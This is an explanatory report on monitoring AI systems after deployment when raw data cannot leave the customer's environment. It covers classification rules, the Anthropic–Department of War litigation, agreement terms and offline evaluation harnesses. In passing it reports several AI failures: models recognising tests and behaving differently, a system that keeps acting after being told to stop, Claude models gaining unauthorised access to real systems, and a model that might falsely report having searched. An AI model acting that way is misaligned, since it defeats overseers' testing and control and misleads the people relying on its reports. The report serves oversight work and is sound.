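# Monitoring AI systems after deployment when raw data cannot leave the customer's environment

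## What has to be monitored, and why the raw data stays put

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once people use it for real work. With most commercial systems, the company that built the model does much of the measuring, because prompts and answers pass through its servers. But an intelligence agency, a hospital or a bank may run a language model on documents it has no right to show to an outside company, so the people who know the model best cannot see how it behaves.

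The vendor is the company that built or supplies the model, and the customer runs or uses it. The protected environment is the customer's network or facility. Raw data means the prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and tool logs inside that environment, as opposed to statistics or summaries made from them. Tool logs record the searches, file operations and other actions that the model triggers. An air-gapped environment has no network connection to the outside, so everything enters or leaves by a controlled transfer, for instance on a disc that an officer scans and carries across. Where networks of different classification are linked, the link runs through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or system that moves data between them under fixed rules. Nothing should leave by any route without a release review, in which people or software check whether it is allowed to.

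The example system, which is invented, is an air-gapped document assistant at a government agency. Staff ask it questions, and it searches the agency's archive, reads what it finds and drafts an answer. It answers 250,000 prompts a week, about 25 a minute around the clock. At two minutes per exchange, reviewing one week's traffic would take some 8,300 hours, which is full-time work for more than 200 people.

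### Why tests before release leave a gap

Developers test models before release, and careful customers test them again before accepting them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. Most of these tests run in controlled settings. The same model can respond differently to the same input, and real users vary their requests in more ways than a test can cover. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

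An acceptance test may also be too small to rule out rare errors. Suppose the example system completed 2,000 test tasks, drawn at random from the agency's real work, without one serious error. When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. Here that is 0.15%, or 375 serious errors a week. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that next year's work will look like the work in the test.

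Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) for nuclear-related conversations. In real use, it flagged harmless conversations about current events. A second step, which looked at several flagged conversations together, classified them correctly. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic test data.

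### How a vendor normally finds out

OpenAI sells other companies access to its models through an API. By default, it logs API traffic to look for abuse. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes what a vendor can do with this kind of access. Classifiers, each tuned to one kind of violation, run during conversations, and staff review some of the results. The company can then steer the model's response with added instructions, stop the response, warn the user or close the account. Other software groups conversations by topic, or summarises single exchanges and analyses the summaries account by account. Users also send in feedback, and investigators follow leads from Anthropic's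 own detection tools and enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources.

A lot of this monitoring depends on reading exchanges together. Anthropic points out that a request to click a button on a website may be interface testing or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click looks the same either way. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the example of a thief with stolen passwords, who looks like an employee until someone compares his traffic with the normal pattern.

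Both companies have an interest in being able to inspect customers' exchanges, and neither gave a figure for how much misuse is missed when exchanges are checked one at a time. Still, Anthropic acted on the argument even though it said, in a risk report quoted by Axios, that it expected mandatory 30-day retention to be unpopular and to put its business at real risk. The 30-day minimum remains the default for its most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though eligible customers can use some of those models without it for a limited time.

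Zero data retention is the milder form of confinement. The vendor still hosts the model but discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. Its automated checks still run on each exchange during processing, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains, but they assess each exchange separately. A customer that chooses this option becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. An air gap limits the vendor's monitoring far more, because the model runs on the customer's machines and the vendor receives nothing by default. The middle column below follows OpenAI's terms.

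| What the vendor learns from | Zero data retention, vendor hosts the model | Air gap, customer hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts and answers | Gone, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | Gone |
| Classifiers on each exchange | Still run | Run only if the customer installs them, and the results stay inside |
| Vendor staff reading flagged exchanges | Gone, with the same exception | Gone |
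| Patterns across sessions and accounts | Gone, unless the customer stores the data and lets the vendor's software analyse it | Visible only to the customer |
| Usage statistics and support requests | Remain | Only what passes release review |
| User reports that quote an exchange | Arrive if the customer shares them | Only what passes release review |
| Outside intelligence | Remains | Remains, but the vendor cannot match it against the customer's logs |

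OpenAI and Anthropic are building services in which the customer can hold the stored data while the vendor's automated system searches it for patterns. These services need a connection between the data and the vendor's system, so they do not help the example system. Its vendor has only intelligence from outside the agency. The vendor may learn from another customer that the model misreads a certain kind of table, but not know whether the agency's archive contains many such tables.

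### Why the data may not leave

"Confidential" covers several different duties, and they differ in what a customer may still release.

Contractual restrictions on sharing raw data are the most flexible, because the parties who wrote them can rewrite them. If the client consents, even a verbatim exchange can go to the vendor as a bug report. However, companies told Anthropic that adding another trusted data vendor is a lot of work, because they must notify all their own customers and update their agreements.

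Trade secrets belong to the customer, which can in principle disclose as much as it likes, but removing names does little to protect them. OpenAI counts confidential business plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle, and such material is sensitive because of its subject. A chemical company could safely report that its assistant answers in four seconds and fails on 2% of test questions, but a competitor would learn what the laboratory is working on from a list of the most common topics.

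Medical and banking secrecy works in nearly the opposite way. These duties protect patients and account holders, so the hospital or bank cannot simply waive them. Statistics that nobody can trace to a person are usually much easier to release, although the rules vary by country. Small counts and detailed records can still identify people. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and descriptions of activity in an incident report could help a third party identify the user. Techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to statistics, address this risk. A contract can sometimes let more people hold the data. For example, customers that have signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can process protected health information under certain settings even where OpenAI retains it. Permission to read the data is separate, and many regulated companies told Anthropic that a human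 reviewer has to be one of their own staff. Banks also hold non-public information about companies, which is more like a trade secret. For example, forty prompts about one unannounced merger would reveal the merger without naming any account holder.

Classification is the strictest of these restrictions, and the one where a summary offers the least protection. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do to national security. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, confirms that the order still defines the rules.

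Three provisions of the order matter for monitoring. Anyone who summarises classified information must carry the relevant markings forward to the new document, so summarising the information does not by itself make it releasable. Officials may classify the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that relate to national security, and an error rate for the example system could count as either. They may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together the items reveal an association that they do not reveal separately. For example, a year of weekly prompt counts, broken down by office, could show when an operation began, even if a single count is harmless.

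Obama's order also favours release. It bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. They must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. People who summarise classified material must, whenever practicable, put the sensitive part in a classified addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. So an agency needs a reason other than embarrassment to withhold a poor accuracy figure. Authorised holders can challenge a classification, but appeals can be slow. The final appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO attributes over half of them to agencies that missed their deadlines. A vendor that wants a weekly figure therefore has to agree with the customer beforehand whether it can be released.

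### What there is to watch

The fullest public survey of what to monitor is the one by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They began with 23 papers and ended with 87. Between April and May 2025 NIST also held three workshops, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of its AI Consortium. (The document puts the total at over 250, though those figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The result is six categories, shown here with what each might mean for the example system:

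- Functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended. Are the assistant's answers still correct?
- Operational, or whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure. Does search respond, and do all the servers run the same version?
- Human factors, or whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality. Do analysts check the cited documents, or just paste the draft?
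- Security, or whether the system is secure against attacks and misuse. Is someone using it to gather files outside his job?
- Compliance, or whether it adheres to regulations and directives. Does it keep the records that the agency's rules demand?
- Large-scale impacts, or whether it promotes human flourishing. If every office relies on the same assistant, do they all inherit the same mistake?

One workshop participant asked, "How to conduct monitoring in an air-gapped, secure environment?" In AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues list the question under the barrier that monitoring may itself infringe security and privacy, but they leave it open. The closest they come to an answer is a footnote about tools that an organisation runs entirely within its own environment. Leaving the question open fits the report's purpose. *New Report*, NIST's web announcement of the survey, describes its primary contribution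 as identifying, organising and documenting challenges. AI 800-4 accordingly records what practitioners find hard and does not supply methods. It is a good checklist of what a monitoring plan could leave out, but it gives no evidence on which omission does the most harm.

Alarms in the same category can have different causes, such as drift, misuse or a fault in the serving software. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy, even when the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) have not changed. For example, accuracy may fall after the agency adds a collection of badly scanned cables. Misuse is use that breaks the law, the contract or the customer's own rules. A fault in the serving software is a fault in the programs that load the model, feed it documents and return its answers. For example, an update might cut every long document off halfway, so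 that a sound model answers from only half the text.

An unauthorised action is one the model takes that nobody asked for or permitted. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after a user tells it to stop. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Rao and colleagues group unauthorised actions with misuse by people, under security. Investigators need to separate the two because the next step is to question an employee in a case of misuse, but to restrict the model after an unauthorised action.

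All four can produce the same change in a summary statistic. Suppose that in one week the share of the example system's answers that cite no document rises from 4% to 9%, or from 10,000 answers to 22,500. The new scans may be unreadable, or the update may be dropping passages before they reach the model. An employee may be running a script that strips out citations while it harvests files. Or the model may have started to skip the search step and report that it searched. To find out which explanation is right, someone with permission to see raw data has to read a few hundred of the exchanges alongside the tool logs.

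## Agreeing who may see what

Before the example system answers its first prompt, the agency and the vendor have to agree who can read the prompts and answers, who runs the classifiers, who can change the model and who can stop it. A customer can grant any one of these permissions without the others, though people often treat them as a single question about trust. A hospital could let a vendor's engineer read twenty failed answers without letting her switch the assistant off. A vendor could also have the power to close an account whose prompts and answers it never reads.

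The defaults depend mostly on who runs the machines. A vendor may run its own service inside a classified cloud (data centres that a cloud company operates for secret government work), or it may give the cloud company a finished model to host there. On an air-gapped network, the customer holds the weights and runs everything, as the agency does with the example system. Many businesses use the vendor's ordinary commercial service with zero data retention. A contract can change most of the entries below.

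| Arrangement | Who can see prompts | Who runs classifiers | Who changes the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own service in a classified cloud | Customer, plus cleared vendor staff if the contract lets them | Vendor | Vendor, with whatever approval the customer requires | Vendor or customer |
| Model hosted by a cloud company in a classified cloud | Customer, plus the cloud company if its contract lets it | Customer or cloud company | Vendor supplies a new model, customer approves it | Customer or cloud company |
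| Weights on the customer's air-gapped network | Customer | Customer | Vendor supplies a new model, customer installs it | Customer |
| Commercial service with zero data retention | Customer, plus the vendor's software during processing | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor or customer |

Zero retention leaves the vendor with the updates and the off switch, so a promise about storage tells a customer very little about control.

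### A vendor with clearances and no view

The best-documented case comes from a lawsuit. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of the department's systems, and Anthropic sued.

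The department feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, so the company had to show the courts how little access it had. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, the company has no ongoing access to a deployed model. It cannot see or operate any classifier or other monitoring software that runs alongside the model, and it cannot directly see how the department uses the model. In practice, Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment.

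According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited safeguard that records a risk score for prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block an answer or change the model's behaviour. The two prohibitions were purely contractual.

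The government produced nothing to rebut this evidence, and by August it had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Anthropic did have a strong reason to stress its powerlessness, because it was accused of planning sabotage. The evidence also means that Anthropic could not tell whether the department was complying with the prohibitions, which is a problem for anyone who relied on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation, but he would have known of one only if somebody had told him.

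The department had granted Anthropic Top Secret clearances for its facilities and personnel after 18 months of vetting, so security clearance was not the obstacle. A clearance authorises someone to see classified information of a given level, but it does not entitle them to see any particular system's logs. The risk scores are useful only if someone at the department reads them, and Anthropic cannot find out whether anyone does unless the department tells it.

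The department also worried about drift, which Under Secretary Emil Michael described as Claude degrading when Anthropic introduced new data. The court answered that a deployed model is static and cannot degrade on its own. The weights do stay fixed, but drift can happen without any change to them, and on the facts of this case only the department and its contractors could notice it.

Anthropic did once learn something about how its model was being used, and one of its executives asked a defence contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei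 told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. The California court noted that he identified no action the company had taken to stop anything. Anthropic had no agreed way to ask about a use, so Michael treated its question to a contractor as evidence of a threat.

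### OpenAI's claim to verify its own limits

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that OpenAI runs in a classified cloud. The company also runs the "safety stack", meaning the classifiers and other protective software around the model, and says it has full discretion over it. Cleared engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI does not supply models for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone.

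It also named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It wrote that the architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating classifiers.

That would be far more than Anthropic had, but the post leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it. OpenAI does not say who sees the classifier results, or whether a classifier can block a request or only record it. "In the loop" could mean that researchers read flagged exchanges every day, or that they advise on the design without reading any. The post also does not make clear who must approve a change to a classifier inside the classified cloud, or whether any finding can reach OpenAI's managers who lack clearance. The contract clauses in the post all concern what the department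 may do with the system, and none gives OpenAI a right to see logs.

The wording of those clauses also makes violations hard to detect. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. By March 2, the parties had added a clause that prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. If an analyst asks for everything known about one man, a classifier can detect that this is a search for a person. But it usually cannot establish whether he is American, what legal authority the analyst has, or whether the surveillance is intentional in the contract's sense. Someone would need to read the exchange and then ask the department about the case behind it.

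Another commitment from the March update is much easier to check. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. A list of user accounts, sorted by agency, would be enough to verify that.

In an internal memo published by the news site The Information and summarised by the California court, Amodei called the safety layer agreed in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His opinion needs some discounting because he was a competitor who had lost the department's business hours earlier. OpenAI also criticised its competitors, writing that other laboratories had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings support much of this claim for Claude Gov, although Anthropic's training of the model remained as a safeguard.

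Both criticisms could be right. OpenAI's arrangement can support better monitoring than Claude Gov had because the vendor runs the software, but whether it does depends on terms the post does not set out. The only remedy OpenAI names for a violation is terminating the contract, and it would first have to detect the violation.

### Two courts on what an update means

Anthropic challenged two designations, which Hegseth had made under different statutes, and got opposite results.

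The California case concerned a statute about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that definition, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and should have heard from the company before acting. The court also doubted that the government really feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal determination, Michael had written to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

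The court saw no emergency in what a future model might contain, because the department decides when to deploy a new model. Claude cannot be patched like conventional software, so Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement on prompts that mimic real work, and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

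The government offered no evidence that this testing would miss a flaw that Anthropic had planted. This was a serious weakness in its case, but the lack of evidence does not prove that the tests would find such a flaw, since some models can recognise a test.

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit could review it. Before the hearing, the judges asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The court upheld the designation even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts. Jones Walker, a law firm, had thought the technical case for the designation would fail if the judges read the evidence as the California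 court had.

The court ruled two to one on September 25 in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into each version of Claude, and the department will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to the opinion as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Katsas made a similar point at the hearing in May, when he told Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether one looked at the current model or the one the department would need three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority concluded the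 department reasonably feared a design that would stop Claude from doing work the department considers authorised and necessary.

The two courts disagreed more about which fact matters than about how Claude works. Testing before approval protects a customer from a harmful new model, but it doesn't help if the vendor declines to build the model the customer wants. The agency in the example has this protection but still depends on its vendor, because it can reject a replacement but cannot train one.

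Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whichever vendor replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

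Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say such petitions are usually unlikely to succeed, but they see better odds here because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. For now, Anthropic remains excluded from defence work.

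The majority's reading is awkward for anyone drafting a monitoring agreement. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that it could cover a software company that can push updates or cut off a customer for not paying. By the same logic, it could cover a vendor's classifier that blocks requests. OpenAI says it runs and updates such classifiers at its own discretion, which looks closer to the statutory definition than anything Anthropic could do to a deployed Claude Gov model. The obvious difference is that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and the majority itself attributed Anthropic's exclusion to its refusal of that term. A vendor with such technical powers may therefore avoid designation only while the department is content with the contract.

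### Other vendors, and Microsoft's business records

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Axios reported that other model makers, unlike Anthropic, agreed to that standard. In February Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors and that none had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies.

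An agreement on lawful use settles what the customer may do, but not who keeps the logs or who reads them. Two vendors could sign the same clause, and one might have staff with security clearances read flagged exchanges while the other received no information after delivering the model. The clause makes monitoring harder in one respect, because a reviewer has to know which legal authority applied before she can call a use a violation. The log alone might be enough if the contract banned a category of use outright.

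A vendor that hosts a service can learn something about how a customer uses it without reading the customer's content. In 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records and did not read the customer's content. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the services the Israeli defence ministry was using.

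Business records can show that a customer bought a lot of storage and certain AI services, but not what is in a recording. Microsoft also knew where to look because journalists had told it, and it had records of consumption because the customer's work ran on its machines. The vendor of the example system has a licence, some support requests and a history of which models it delivered, from which it could not even tell whether use had doubled.

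### Reading without a veto

Vendors have a reasonable case for monitoring how a government uses their models. They know the models' failures better than the customer does, and a lawful use can still be beyond what a model does reliably. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of Claude's capabilities and failure modes, and that it was not second-guessing how the department runs operations. Anthropic also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Secrecy strengthens the case, because a person whom a classified system has wrongly profiled will probably never know and so cannot complain, and the office that made the mistake may prefer not to look for it. OpenAI also wanted monitoring, through classifiers and cleared researchers, even though it accepted all lawful purposes and Anthropic did not.

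The opposing case is mostly about who decides. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the department and decline its business. He objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. According to Michael, Anthropic's leadership said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies that it wanted an approval role in operations. If the department did have to make such a call, it would be intolerable for a commander with minutes to act, even if the company always agreed. The government's lawyer also told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect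 of new red lines". Letting more people read operational prompts also increases the risk of a leak.

Most of these objections are about approving and stopping. They are much weaker against a vendor employee who reads a sample of exchanges inside the facility a week later and can only report what she finds. She could still leak information, but clearances and small samples reduce that risk, and the department already accepts it with the contractors who run its platforms.

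If the reader has no power to act, the customer may ignore the report. The vendor's last resort is then to withhold the next model, but the D.C. Circuit majority has treated influence over the next model as a supply chain risk. So the report needs to go to someone who can act on it and who does not work for the office under review. In an American agency, that could be the inspector general, its internal watchdog.

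### What to write into the agreement

The parties should agree on the following points before deployment, because their bargaining positions change once staff depend on the system. The figures and terms for the example system are invented.

- Readers of raw data. The agreement names the roles that may read prompts, outputs and tool logs, the clearance each role needs and how much it may read. In the example system, classifiers flag 0.2% of prompts, or 500 a week. Agency reviewers read all of them, which takes about 17 hours at two minutes each. Two cleared vendor engineers read 50 of the 500 on site and take no copies away.
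- Records. The agency keeps prompts, outputs and tool logs for 180 days, and longer if they belong to an open inquiry. Nobody in an office under review can delete them.
- Classifiers. The parties decide who writes them, who sets the thresholds, who sees the scores and whether they may block a request. Here the vendor writes them, the agency installs them, both see the scores inside the facility, and only the agency can turn blocking on.
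- Limits that a reviewer can check. "No unlawful surveillance" requires a legal opinion on each exchange. The example agreement instead obliges staff to enter a case number before they search for a named person, so a reviewer can look up the authority for the search.
- Figures that may leave. The agency's classification officials approve a short list in advance, such as a monthly error rate, and name the person who decides on anything else.
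- Questions about use. The vendor may put a question to a named official outside the office concerned, who must answer within ten working days, even if the answer is only that the use was authorised. Asking does not count as a breach or as a demand for approval.
- New models. The agency tests each one and may refuse it. The vendor must disclose any restriction it has added since the last version, and must support the old version for 12 months after offering a replacement.
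- Stopping. The vendor has no remote switch. The agency must suspend a function within 24 hours if its reviewers confirm a failure from an agreed list, for example that the assistant has invented a source in a report about a named person.
- Outside checks. Cleared auditors, whom neither party can dismiss alone, may inspect the records of both.
- The end of the contract. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. In the example, either side must give the same notice, and the monitoring staff and their access to the logs stay in place until the last user has moved to another system.

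## Running evaluations inside the environment

The example agreement lets a monthly error rate leave the agency, and the most direct way to produce one is to test the model. An evaluation harness is software that runs a fixed set of test tasks on a model and scores the answers. If the harness runs inside the protected environment, the customer can measure accuracy without showing any prompts to outsiders. But everything the harness needs must first cross the air gap.

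In March 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), they want an evaluation harness that can assess any vendor's system on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped machines. DIU also wants to test whether people working with an AI system do better than either would alone, as Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports. The solicitation shows only what the agencies would like to have, and the open tools available today cover part of that.

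### Carrying the harness in

In the example system (all its figures here are invented), the agency's test team starts on a connected machine outside the environment. The team lists everything that could change a score, including the harness, the Python packages it depends on, the grading model, the questions and the sampling settings. For each item, the team records an exact version number and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A loose version label isn't enough, because it can refer to different files over time. NIST distributes Dioptra, its AI test platform, as container images, which are packages that hold a program and what it needs to run. NIST's *Download the Container Images* recommends numbered releases for production use, because a label such as "dev" points to the latest development build.

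The team then copies all of this into one archive. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has a similar procedure for a logging tool and warns that the preparation machine and the air-gapped machine must run the same operating system. Before the transfer, the team should install the archive on a spare machine with the network cable unplugged, because model software may try to download a missing file when it starts. A forum thread, *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, describes a setting that makes vLLM, a program for serving language models, use only local copies. Some of the advice in the thread seems to come from a bot, which is another reason to test the setup offline.

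Next, the team signs the archive with a private key. The receiving side uses the matching public key to check who built the archive and whether anyone has altered it. NIST signs its Dioptra images and tells users not to use one that fails the check. But NIST keeps the public key in the same repository as the software, so an intruder who took over the repository could replace both. To guard against this, an agency can fetch the key once, by a separate route, and store it inside its environment.

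A signature does not show that software is safe, so someone also has to scan it. In *The Secure Container Image Mirror*, Grzybowski and Morse (2023) describe how their team at Sandia National Laboratories moves container images between two networks through a diode, a device that passes data in one direction only. A scanner rates the known vulnerabilities in each image, and an image is not sent if its worst rating exceeds a set limit. The diode cannot send back a confirmation, so the sender never learns whether a file arrived. Software on the receiving side checks a keyed fingerprint of each file, and it had found no mismatch when the paper was written. The median transfer took about three and a half minutes, but a degraded diode could take two and a half days. A delay that long is tolerable for a monthly test, but less so for a team waiting to check an urgent fix.

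Inside the environment, the agency's staff verify the signature again and install the archive offline. They first run a small public model on ten public questions. If the scores differ from those on the outside machine, something went wrong during the transfer.

### What the open tools support offline

Inspect, the open-source framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the closest fit for a language model. AISI's *Model Providers* explains that Inspect can load weights from a folder on the local disk, or send questions to any server with the same interface as OpenAI's API. Loading the weights tests the model alone. If the assistant has a compatible interface, sending questions through it also tests the assistant's search and serving software. The agency should test the whole assistant routinely and load the weights separately when it needs to locate a fault.

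Inspect can send the answers to a grading model on a second local server. With vLLM, however, it keeps only one server entry per model name. If the agency graded the assistant with an older copy of the same model under the same name, both sets of requests would go to one server, and the model would grade its own answers. Grading with a different model avoids this problem. AISI's *Engineering Playbook* covers the infrastructure around evaluations, including how to isolate them.

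Dioptra is better at keeping records. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, it takes snapshots of an experiment's resources so that others can reproduce the experiment, and tracks the full history of experiments and their inputs. It runs on the customer's own machines and can read test data from a local folder. The standard installation in NIST's *Prepare Your Deployment* fetches a template from GitHub, so an air-gapped customer has to bring in a copy. Sites that cannot download the container images can build them locally from the source code by following NIST's *Build the Container Images*. Release 1.1.0 has user logins, but NIST lists access controls as "coming soon", so an agency with secret test questions should give Dioptra its own machine and restrict who can log in.

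The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) would help the example agency least, because its tools mostly concern images. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), gives image classification and object detection as JATIC's initial focus. Checkmaite, the program built to connect the JATIC tools, still handles only those two kinds of problem, according to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*. Users install it from a repository that requires permission (OpenTeams, *Setup checkmaite*), so an air-gapped site would again need to import a copy. JATIC has funding until fiscal year 2029. CDAO, its parent office, has become the Super Intelligence Office, but existing programmes continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

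### The reference run and the schedule

When the agency accepts the assistant, it runs the full test on the final hardware and software and records the scores. It compares every later run with this reference run. The vendor's own scores are a poor substitute because the vendor tested on other machines with other documents. The team also saves every answer and the list of documents used to produce it, because it cannot tell from the scores alone which answers changed in a later run.

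It also runs the test three times, because answers vary from run to run. Inspect's provider for local Hugging Face models, for example, samples words at random unless the user turns this off. The repeats show how many answers change between identical runs. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

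If a question asks for the latest report on a subject and a newer report arrives in May, the answer in the key becomes wrong, although the assistant works as before. The agency therefore also keeps a frozen copy of the archive and runs the questions against both that copy and the live archive. A fall in both scores suggests a fault in the model or the software. If only the live score falls, the staff should check the new documents and the answer key first.

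The example agency has three occasions for testing:

- Every night, the assistant answers 50 questions, and an alarm goes off if fewer than 38 answers are correct. At 90% accuracy, chance alone would trigger it about once in three years. A fall to 60% would trigger it on nearly any night.
- Every month, it answers 350 questions, about as many prompts as the agency's staff send in 14 minutes.
- After any change to the model, serving software, search index or standing instructions, the team repeats the full run before staff use the new version. It makes one change at a time where it can, so that it knows what caused a fall.

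The agency should decide before the first run what result would make it withdraw a function. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* lists "clear indicators for sunsetting capabilities" among the things a programme should have established. Without an agreed threshold, an office that depends on the assistant can keep delaying withdrawal to wait for the next month's score.

### Whose questions to use

The vendor can supply questions that test known weaknesses of its models, such as reading tables that run over two pages. Those questions also let it compare results across customers. But the vendor has never seen the agency's archive, and its next model may have learned the answers in training.

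The agency therefore writes its own questions from real work. The test team draws past prompts at random, with a quota for each office so that the busiest one does not dominate. It leaves in any typing errors and does not fill in missing context. Two analysts write the correct answer independently and then resolve any disagreement. Each analyst spends half an hour per question, so 700 questions take 700 hours in total. The agency uses 350 of them every month and seals the other 350. Neither the vendor nor the staff who tune the assistant may see either set, and the team stores the answers where the assistant's search cannot reach them, since it could otherwise score well by looking them up.

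A third kind of question, the known-answer item, goes into live traffic. The test team sends questions with established answers through accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts. These show whether the assistant works under the conditions staff face, including heavy load and restricted folders. The agency sends 350 a month, which is 0.03% of its traffic. The team keeps a private list of the items so that it can remove them from usage figures. It also checks each account's permissions, because the right answer for someone without access to a file may be that the assistant found nothing. The team should not plant invented documents to support a question, since an analyst might find one and believe it.

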